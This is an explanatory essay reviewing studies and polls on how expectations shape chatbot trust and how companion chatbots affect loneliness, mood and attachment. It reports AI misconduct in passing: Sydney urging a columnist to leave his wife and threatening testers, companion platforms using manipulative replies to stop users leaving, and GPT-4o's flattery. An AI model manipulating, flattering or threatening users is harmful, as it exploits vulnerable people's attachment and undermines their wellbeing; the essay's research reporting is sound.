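People usually hear about a chatbot before they use it. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues that tested how much what they hear matters. The researchers asked 310 people to talk with a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they told one group that the chatbot had no motives, a second that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked with a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and the other half with a version of ELIZA.

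In one experiment, researchers gave three groups of people the same chatbot and changed only how they described it. Of those told that it was caring, 88% believed it afterwards, and 79% of the neutral group believed that it had no motives. Only 44% of those told that it was manipulative believed that it was. People in the "caring" group also rated its mental health advice more highly.

The university's account suggests that people try to see the good in AI, as they do in each other. Liu suggests instead that a warning to be suspicious prompts people to form their own opinion. Some may also have compared the warning with half an hour of ordinary conversation and found no sign of deceit. Even so, 44% is a large share, given that the chatbot treated nobody worse. A chatbot's pleasant manner evidently does not persuade everyone who has reason to distrust it.

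The descriptions also affected the conversations. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer. Those who thought it was manipulative wrote more negatively and received more negative replies, and the gap between the groups widened as the conversations went on. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, because a language model roughly matches the tone of the conversation so far, whereas ELIZA can only reply with lines from its script.

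A person's own conversations are therefore not independent evidence about a chatbot. Someone who expects kindness from a language model is likely to write kindly and receive a kind answer, which seems to confirm the expectation. ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, a report on the experiment, opens with the half-joking advice to keep telling yourself that AI is your friend if you want a good experience with it. Doing so may well make the conversation more pleasant, but it doesn't make the system safer.

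People can also keep favourable expectations of an AI despite a discouraging description. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people did a task faster and better when they falsely believed an AI was helping them, even if the researchers had told them it would perform badly. The experiment concerned usefulness rather than danger, but like the GPT-3 and ELIZA study, it suggests that a warning has less effect than a recommendation.

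### Whether weak chatbots make later ones seem safer

Many people's first chatbot could do very little harm, such as the SmarterChild bot that teenagers used in 2001. There is very little direct evidence for the plausible idea that such experiences lead people to underestimate the risks of later systems. No well-known study has followed people from their first chatbot to a much more capable one and measured how their estimates of risk changed.

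Research on other subjects makes it plausible that familiarity makes chatbots seem harmless. Repeated contact with something neutral tends to make people like it more, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. People also tend to fear familiar hazards less than new ones. For example, someone who drives every day may be nervous about living near a nuclear power station. We can only guess whether either finding carries over from a chatbot like SmarterChild to an agent that can send emails.

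The experiment with GPT-3 and ELIZA comes close to testing the effect of early contact, because it randomly assigned people to a weak or a stronger chatbot. But participants answered questions about the chatbot they had just used. To test the effect directly, researchers would have to have people use a program like ELIZA, a current chatbot or neither for some weeks, then describe a new system that can spend money and ask all of them how risky it sounds.

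People seem to connect the chatbot they know with AI in general. Manoli and colleagues found that users who felt more similar to their chatbot tended to see AI as less of a threat, with a correlation of −0.25 among ChatGPT users and −0.32 among Replika users. These correlations are fairly weak, but they remained after the researchers allowed for general attitudes to technology. People may be generalising from one pleasant chatbot, but a relaxed outlook could also make a person feel both closer to a chatbot and less threatened by AI.

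Early contact could even have the opposite effect. Someone who remembers how quickly SmarterChild ran out of things to say may find a current chatbot more startling than someone who has never used a worse one. The teenagers of 2001 are now about 40, and in a recent survey people in their thirties and forties were roughly as concerned about AI as those under 30 or over 65. This is weak evidence about SmarterChild in particular, since people that age have had many other experiences, but it gives no sign that early chatbots put that generation at ease.

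### Using chatbots while worrying about AI

Pew Research Center questioned 3,488 adults in June for that survey, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Over roughly the same years, chatbots went from being a novelty to being used by about half of adults, so wider use has not made the public calmer about AI.

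The same is true across age groups. Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) reports that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, against 23% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 55% of the younger group are more concerned than excited about AI, about the same as the older group, so use is far from the only influence on whether people think AI is safe. This does not contradict the link between use and trust in the metaphor study, because young users could still be more trusting than young non-users.

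Much of the worry is about things a user would never notice in a conversation. In the June survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a September poll of 2,051 adults, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use them to harm others. Workers tended to expect fewer jobs overall, but more of them thought AI would make their own jobs easier than harder.

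Other polls show a similar split between personal use and opinions of the technology. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) contrasts that share with the much larger share who use chatbots. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports high concern about AI among people who also ask it about their health and household budgets. Many drivers similarly think the roads are dangerous but feel safe in their own car. Some people may also use chatbots they don't think are safe because an employer or school expects it.

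People often believe that a medium influences others more than it influences them. Communication researchers call this the third-person effect, and it might explain why adults who are content with their own chatbot use think chatbots harm lonely people. The polls cannot confirm this, because a proper test would ask the same people to rate the same risk for themselves and for others. Some evidence from young adults also counts against it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad both for society and for them personally.

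People may avoid chatbots for reasons other than fear. In a Pew Research Center survey, 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% named concern about their personal information and 45% doubted the accuracy of the answers. The survey offered only five possible reasons, and none was that the chatbot might influence or upset the user, so it cannot show how many people stay away because they think a conversation itself could harm them.

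### Tay and Sydney

Some people have formed their view of chatbots from ones that behaved badly in public. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that spoke like an American teenager, on Twitter. The company had good reason to expect a friendly reception, because its chatbot Xiaoice had already talked with millions of people in China. Within hours, users got Tay to post racist abuse and praise for Hitler, in some cases by telling it to repeat what they typed. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day and apologised.

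Xiaoice's record was a poor guide to how Tay would behave with different users on a public network. Someone who exchanged a few jokes with Tay that morning might also have found it harmless, because its insults were aimed at other people. Much of the public reaction was ridicule or anger at Microsoft and the users who had provoked Tay, rather than fear of Tay itself.

Reactions were more uneasy in February 2023, when Microsoft gave a limited number of people access to a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Other testers posted exchanges in which it insulted or threatened them. Microsoft said very long sessions could confuse the model, and limited each conversation to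 five turns. Sydney alarmed some users, while others complained that the limit had spoiled it.

It is hard to tell whether either episode had a lasting effect on opinion. Earlier research reviewed by Manoli and colleagues found that people who see one AI system make a mistake may think less of other AI systems too. According to Pew Research Center, most of the rise in concern since 2021 among Americans aged 30 and over came in the first two years. Sydney appeared in that period, but so did ChatGPT and a lot of news about both.

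Sydney's manner was also a poor guide to the danger. It told Roose it loved him, in a conversation he found deeply unsettling, and it threatened a tester. But it could only search the web and produce text, so it couldn't carry out its threats. A polite agent with access to someone's email account could do more harm.

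## What talking to a chatbot does to mood and loneliness

People often say they feel better after talking to a chatbot, and experiments lasting up to a week support this. In experiments lasting two weeks to a month, chatbots have mostly reduced loneliness no more than a diary or a word game. In the largest of these, participants who were asked to have a personal conversation with AI every day ended up lonelier than the rest. Researchers have also followed users for about a year, but those users chose how much to use a chatbot, so it is hard to separate the effects of use from the reasons for it.

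Researchers also measure loneliness in different ways. Some ask people to rate how lonely they feel right now on a scale from 1 to 100. Others use a questionnaire such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale, with questions about how often someone lacks companionship or has nobody to talk to. A widower might rate his loneliness much lower after a good phone call but answer the questionnaire the same way he did last month.

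### One conversation to one week

The shortest experiments have had the most encouraging results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) began with customers' reviews of apps. In To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?*, De Freitas reports that 4% of ChatGPT reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with as many as 20% for one companion app. Companion apps whose reviews mentioned loneliness more often received higher star ratings. He concludes that people who used the apps to feel less lonely got more out of them. But customers who felt as lonely as before may have deleted the app without writing a review.

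The experiments are better evidence. Participants rated their loneliness before and after talking with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?*, their loneliness fell significantly, about as much as it did for people who talked with another person. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports that talking with a person was the only other activity that reduced loneliness as much.

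The researchers also gave the chatbot different instructions. A chatbot told to be useless did not change loneliness, a helpful one without empathy reduced it slightly, and a helpful, friendly and empathetic one reduced it most. The relief therefore depended on what the chatbot wrote, not just on spending 15 minutes typing to a machine.

In a longer experiment, about 1,100 people rated their loneliness every day for a week, and one group also talked daily with a companion chatbot the researchers had built. The conversations continued to make people feel less lonely. One participant wrote that "it feels really amazing to have someone (or something, I guess) listen".

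People who rate their loneliness just before and after a friendly chat can guess which answer the researchers hope for. Repeated relief also may not lead to lasting change. If a woman talks to a chatbot every day, her loneliness rating might fall from 60 to 53 after each conversation and return to 60 by the next afternoon. The chatbot would have helped her seven times in a week, but she would be as lonely as when she started. The Stanford Social Innovation Review therefore describes the result as a reduction in momentary loneliness over a day and a week.

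### Two weeks with a chatbot, a fellow student or a diary

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues tested whether daily conversations have a longer-lasting effect. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people have left their friends behind. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, some students spent two weeks messaging Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be highly supportive. Others messaged a randomly selected first-year student, and the rest wrote a brief journal entry each day.

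The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who messaged another student. It fell by about 2% both among those who messaged the chatbot and among those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

Without the journal group, the 2% fall might have looked like a small benefit of the chatbot. New students gradually make friends, and people who feel unusually lonely when they join a study often feel less lonely two weeks later whatever they do. The journal group went through the same changes without a chatbot. The Star's headline, "Talking to an AI Chatbot will just make you lonelier", is wrong about this experiment, because the chatbot's users became very slightly less lonely.

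According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, students were in a less negative mood right after using the chatbot. This relief was brief, and the chatbot had no lasting benefit beyond that of a diary.

The comparison with another student is less well controlled. In a summary for the newsletter BrainPost, Metko notes that the human pairs met in person at the start. They could also have had lunch together or discovered that they took the same course. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether messages from a person are better than messages from a chatbot. It is more realistic as a test of what a lonely student should try, because the chance of meeting is one of the advantages of texting a person.

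Li's alternative explanation is that chatbot users "never have the chance to give something back". A student who helps a homesick classmate may feel needed as well as supported. The experiment did not test this idea separately, but researchers could do so by comparing students who only receive support from a classmate with students who also give it.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

After surveying Replika users, Guingrich and Graziano ran a randomised trial for *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They assigned 183 American adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished did their task on more than six days a week on average.

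The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, or in social health, a measure of how satisfied people are with their relationships and their place in a community. The Replika group expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and on day 14, but not on day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people, which could be a good sign if it led someone to phone a friend, but could also mean that the chatbot had reminded people of what they lacked.

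Participants' beliefs about the chatbot's effects did not match their measured social health. Those who saw Replika as more human-like were much more likely to say that it had improved their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 on day 21. But they scored no better on social health, which was also measured from their own answers. The favourable answers in the earlier survey of Replika users may likewise reflect how people saw the chatbot more than what it did.

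The trial gives mixed support to the theory that people who want company are more likely to see a mind in a machine. Participants who wanted company at the start anthropomorphised Replika more (a correlation of 0.40), but those who scored high on the loneliness scale did not (0.03). The two measures can differ because someone can be lonely for years and no longer look for company.

In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents from the Replika group had kept using the app, compared with 62% of those from the group that played word games. Replika was no more habit-forming than word games for people who had not sought out a companion app.

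With about 78 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.45 of a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). The result therefore rules out a large average improvement or decline, but not a modest one.

### Four weeks with warmer and cooler chatbots

Guingrich and Graziano also review a larger experiment, in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed and others used one of two voices, and the researchers varied whether the topics were personal. Neither difference had a significant effect. Across all the groups, people became slightly less lonely over the month and spent slightly less time with others. Because everyone used the chatbot, the time of year or another outside influence could have caused both changes. Participants who talked longer were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot,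 but they chose how long to talk.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how far the chatbot behaved like a friend. They used Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta that anyone can download and modify. As such a model processes a conversation, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a further list of numbers, v, that pushes replies towards friendship when they add it to the activations h:

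h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets how warm the chatbot is. At λ = 1, it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1, it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 it behaved as Meta had trained it to. An ordinary instruction to be friendly or formal is easier to undo, because a user can ask the chatbot to change its manner, whereas such requests had little effect on the modified model in simulated tests. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as theirs at λ = 0.28.

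Researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. Participants talked with one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their health, career or relationships, and the other half debated government policy.

The results are the clearest evidence of a novelty effect, a response that weakens as something becomes familiar. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19. People also felt better after talking with a warm version than with a cool one, by about 2.5 points on average, but the lift in mood shrank over the month. Users never rated the warm versions as significantly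 more helpful.

Most people liked moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) best and were put off by the warmest version. The appeal of a warm manner mostly disappears within a month, which matters for preference training because raters who compare two replies only once would still reward it.

Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Users of the warm versions were about 6 points sadder, and sadness rose over the month in all groups, even though people felt less and less understood. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so they may have been reacting to the ending rather than growing steadily more attached. About 23% of participants grew sadder about the endings while coming to like the chatbot less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence. Another 45% grew sadder and came to like it more.

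The warm version made conversations more pleasant than the cool version did. After four weeks, though, there was no detectable difference between the two in people's emotional health, a questionnaire score combining well-being, depression and anxiety. The estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. For social health, which combined loneliness and social contact, the estimated difference was 0.04, and its interval also included zero.

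The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more. Participants who discussed personal problems ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked with the chatbot only once, to find out whether the personal conversations had done harm. The people who discussed their problems had about the same emotional health as this group, and those who debated policy had better emotional health. So the personal conversations may have had no effect, and the daily debates may have helped. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is weaker than the others. They also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

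### Daily personal conversations in France

In early 2026, the French economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026). They asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, about experiences, feelings, goals or worries. A comparison group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the number of participants at 12,365.

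The people who received this request became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the comparison group. They also felt more depressed, ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time with friends and family. Yet they described their conversations with AI as pleasant, on average more so than the comparison group did, so a survey that asked only about enjoyment would have made the month look like a success.

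The economists compared everyone who received the request, whether or not they complied, with everyone who did not receive it. This avoids bias from self-selection, because the people who talked to an AI every day might have been those with the fewest other people to talk to. The method probably also understates the effect on people who complied.

Even so, the effect may be small. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, expected about 8,000 people to finish the study and calculated that they could reliably detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations. If people's life satisfaction typically varies by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, that change would be 0.12 points. An effect of that size could matter across a country but would be hard for one person to notice.

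Before the experiment, the economists wrote down two opposite predictions. Talking to AI might help people put their worries into words and cope with them, leaving them more able to see others. Or it might encourage rumination, which is going over a problem repeatedly without resolving it, and might replace time with other people. The results fit the second prediction. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. For example, a man annoyed with his sister could spend half an hour each evening explaining why to a sympathetic chatbot, and cancel their Sunday dinner.

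Rumination might have little to do with AI, however. The comparison group had no daily task, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of dwelling on personal matters every day. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would have helped to separate the two. The economists also did not read the conversations, and relied on participants to report how often they talked to the chatbot. The increase in dinners eaten alone is harder to attribute to gloomy thoughts, because people were counting meals rather than rating their feelings, although they counted from memory.

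### A year of use

Few people would agree to use or avoid chatbots for a year for a study, so long studies follow people who make their own choices. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months to see whether changes in chatbot use came before changes in loneliness or followed them.

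The result depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, they found that people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, greater chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk and Dunn say that loneliness may lead people to chatbots and that chatbots may then make it worse, but they call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, also notes that the study was observational and relied on self-reports.

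Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. In their subtitle, they say that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being", but their evidence for this is indirect. Chatbot use in the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, after the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and for use at the second survey. However, heavy users in the first survey tended to still be heavy users in the second, when heavier use was associated with lower well-being. Through this indirect link, one standard deviation more early use was associated with well-being only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower.

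Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of their lower well-being. Chatbots may have displaced human company, or some users may have had little company before they started using the app. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not see whether it had fallen since the first.

Many people also did not take the second survey. Over half of the original participants had left the recruitment website, and heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but this cannot replace the missing answers of anyone who dropped out because the chatbot had made things much worse, or because they had become too busy.

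### Why a correlation cannot settle the direction

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI at one point in time about their habits and well-being. Of these users, 237 also donated their chat histories. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users. Among these people, well-being was lower still in those who used chatbots more intensively or disclosed more about themselves.

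More intensive use in general, however, was associated with higher well-being. One reason may be that the measure of intensity included pride in using chatbots, and contented people may be more enthusiastic about their hobbies. The association did not appear when the researchers used chat histories to identify companionship. The result for disclosure was significant when people selected companionship as their main purpose, but not when the researchers inferred companionship from descriptions of the relationship.

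One reason disclosure and low well-being might go together is that people in distress have more painful things to disclose. In the chat histories, about 61% of the conversations in which people disclosed a lot concerned emotional distress, and 18% concerned suicidal thoughts. People may find it easier to tell a chatbot about their distress because they fear judgement less, but the distress could have existed long before the conversation. Zhang and colleagues consider both this possibility and the opposite one, that confiding in a chatbot leaves people worse off.

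Such a correlation can appear even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and half of them use a chatbot for company, compared with a tenth of the others. Then 100 of the 180 users are lonely (56%), compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%). Users are over four times as likely to be lonely because lonely people were more likely to use the chatbot in the first place.

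Suppose the chatbot works, and a fifth of its lonely users stop being lonely. The share of users who are lonely falls from 55% to 44%, which is still more than three times the share among non-users. A survey taken at that point would make the chatbot look harmful even though it had helped, and the results would look much the same if it had instead made some users lonely.

Repeated surveys can show which change came first, but that doesn't establish that one caused the other. A man who loses his job in March might start talking to a chatbot in April and lose touch with his former colleagues by July. The chatbot use would come before the loneliness without having caused it.

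To approximate an experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared the Reddit posts of people who had begun to engage with AI companions with those of similar people who had not. The first group expressed more emotion but also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) presents this as a possible pattern of early comfort and later harm. Because the study matched people by their posts, it could not account for a divorce or an illness that they never wrote about.

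### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the studies are set out by length and by what the researchers compared with chatbot use.

| Study | Length | Comparison | Who decided on use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Talking with a person | Researchers | Similar relief from loneliness |
| beSpacific, on Li | 2 weeks | A diary or another student | Researchers | Same as the diary, worse than the student |
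| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | Researchers | No detectable difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Cooler versions of the chatbot | Researchers | Better mood at first, no difference in health |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Researchers | More loneliness |
| Folk and Dunn | 1 year | Other levels of use | Users | More loneliness on one of two measures |
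| Zhang and colleagues | About 1 year | Other levels of use | Users | No direct link with later well-being |

The same chatbot can look useful or useless depending on what it is compared with. One that is no better than another student may still be better than doing nothing. In a New York pilot programme that Osmonbekov mentions, nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much they would have improved anyway, or whether a weekly phone call from a volunteer would have helped more.

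The timing of the measurements explains much more. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt around the time of a conversation, while Li's team also checked whether loneliness had fallen after two weeks.

Novelty may add to the early benefit. In another experiment that Guingrich and Graziano review, 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks, and both their liking for it and their self-disclosure declined. Mitsuku was much less fluent than a current language model, but Kirk's team found a similar decline with Llama 3.1. A one-week experiment may end while people are still enjoying the novelty. Fading novelty cannot explain why people in the French study became lonelier than the comparison group, because losing a benefit should only return them to where they started. Rumination or the loss of time with other people could explain it.

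Some evidence suggests that chatbots don't generally displace people. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week experiment in which 89 people had daily social or emotional conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot. They became more attached to the chatbot, but they also increasingly liked spending time with other people. This doesn't contradict the French participants' extra dinners alone, because people can like company more without having more of it.

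The experiments also provide little evidence about the people who most want a chatbot's company. Researchers usually recruit ordinary adults and ask them to use a chatbot they might never have chosen. Someone who sees friends three times a week has little loneliness to relieve, and using a chatbot might take time away from those friends. A housebound man who talks with Replika every night has less company to lose and might benefit more, but he might also become more dependent on it. A useful trial would recruit people who already want a companion app, then give half of them access immediately and the other half a credible alternative, such as regular calls from a volunteer.

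### Chatbots built for therapy

The best case for a lasting benefit comes from chatbots built to treat a particular problem. In their study of 1,131 users, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such chatbots had positive results. Kirk and colleagues say their own findings do not cover AI trained for therapy.

In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a language model they had trained to use established methods of psychotherapy. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest joined a waiting list.

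Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The difference, about 3.5 points, is a better estimate of Therabot's effect and is still large. Four weeks later, the total falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points, so the advantage had lasted. Anxiety and concerns about eating and weight also improved more with Therabot.

Unlike the participants in the French experiment, these participants had symptoms to treat and had signed up for help. The conversations also differed. For example, a therapy chatbot can ask someone who avoids parties to plan a short visit to one, whereas a companion may just agree that parties are exhausting. The trial did not test which of these differences mattered.

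A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat. People on it know they are not yet receiving treatment, and some may put off other ways of getting better while they wait. A diary, a self-help book or sessions with a therapist would have been a harder test. The main results concerned symptoms rather than loneliness, and someone can become less depressed without making a friend. The researchers also monitored the conversations for safety and could contact participants who seemed at risk, so the trial tested a chatbot with professional supervision.

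## How attachment and long conversations can cause harm

The trials of companion chatbots mostly lasted a month or less and measured averages across ordinary adults, so they can easily miss harm that builds up slowly in a minority of users. Some people become so attached to one chatbot that they grieve when the company changes it. Others have long conversations in which the chatbot keeps agreeing with a false or despairing belief, and they come away more convinced of it.

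### How one chatbot becomes hard to replace

A user who loses access to a companion chatbot can't replace it as easily as a search engine, because she values its manner and their shared history. It refers to her dog by name, uses the nickname she chose and answers at three in the morning in a style she recognises.

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) explains this with attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe the bond between infants and their caregivers. People who are attached to someone try to stay close, suffer when separated, turn to that person for comfort, and feel more confident elsewhere because they have someone to return to. De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four signs, though he calls the evidence for the last the most tentative.

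He adds that a chatbot can also appeal to people's wish to care for others. Researchers who audited five major companion platforms found that all five used manipulative replies when users tried to leave, such as telling a user that the character existed only for them. A user who closes the app after such a reply gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. In an experiment with ordinary adults, these replies significantly increased engagement, and a company that earns more when people stay longer has little reason to remove them.

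Attachment varies between products. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked it below all their human relationships. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 Replika users about closeness, but recruited them from Reddit forums about the app, where its most devoted customers are likely to gather.

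### Replika's change and the move to GPT-5

As De Freitas and colleagues recount, Italy's privacy regulator told Replika on February 3, 2023, to stop using the personal data of people in Italy, because of reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, responded by removing erotic role play for everyone, including adults in other countries who had paid for it. Chatbots that had gone along with users' advances now answered "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak and rejection, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka allowed people who had signed up before February to restore the earlier version.

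The companions still had their names and faces, and users could still talk to them. De Freitas and colleagues propose that users grieved because they no longer saw the companion as the same individual. Earlier research on families of people with dementia and similar diseases found that changes in a person's moral character or personality disturb relatives' sense of who they are more than memory loss does. By the same reasoning, a companion that remembers everything but suddenly turns cold may seem like a stranger.

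ChatGPT users had a similar but milder experience in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5. De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* reports the main results.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
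| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing the chatbot that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

These are percentages of posts, so they don't show how many users were upset. Suppose a forum usually gets 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative. If 40 people who rarely post each post one complaint, 53 of 140 posts (38%) are negative, even though no regular member feels worse. The mental health figures cover only posts that expressed loss, and they are based on words such as "depressed" rather than a clinician's assessment.

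The timing is more informative than the percentages because Luka and OpenAI chose the dates, so a sudden rise just afterwards is unlikely to reflect distress users would have felt anyway. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, negative posts about Replika remained more common for nearly a month.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms. Reddit users expressed more anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief immediately afterwards, and several of these increases were larger when users lost the features that had sustained the relationship. But unless users had lost access altogether, the researchers included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction, so ordinary updates probably upset people much less.

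### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would permanently withdraw the model from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, partly because most people use ChatGPT without paying and so had no access to it. With more than 800 million weekly users, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

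Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter for *Fortune*, describes a revolt by users who found the newer model cold. During the first withdrawal, a researcher had examined 1,482 posts from the protest movement #Keep4o. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* compares the users' reactions to grief for a dead friend. People who post under a protest slogan are likely to be among the most upset. Some of them also relied on GPT-4o for practical work, so not every complaint was about a lost companion.

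OpenAI said it had used these complaints to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT 26 days after GPT-4o, on March 11. A user who preferred GPT-4o but had moved to its warmer successor, GPT-5.1, would have lost both within a month.

Keeping GPT-4o would not have been clearly safer. Its warmth came with a tendency to flatter, and the people most attached to it would have kept receiving flattering replies. Character.AI faced a similar problem when it announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat. The company wanted to protect these users, but some were very distressed to lose their companions.

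A company can at least choose how it ends such a relationship. In an experiment that Do and colleagues review, people felt less loss when researchers warned them before ending an immersive conversation with an AI, especially if they were strongly attached. Yet Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) write in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that no platform has deliberately designed an ending for its users.

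### Teenagers who knew the companion was artificial

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) found many accounts by young people who grieved even though they knew the chatbot was not a person. A clear reminder that it is software might not protect them. The researchers analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about chatbots and possible overreliance on them.

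One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, although they knew it was not real. Another described a character as dead after an update changed its personality, and a third had a panic attack when they found the site down. Someone else kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. Some users copied their old conversations into a new account to keep the same characters, while others expected that a copy on another service wouldn't feel like the same companion.

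These accounts are hard to reconcile with Roberts's suggestion that users treat a chatbot as a fictional character whose fate hardly matters. Teenagers may begin by pretending and later feel obligations they didn't expect. Chatbots can encourage this; some characters responded as if upset when a user mentioned going away for a while.

The posts also describe benefits. One user practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns with one before using them with anyone else. Some users supported age limits on sexual content but objected to also losing a source of comfort.

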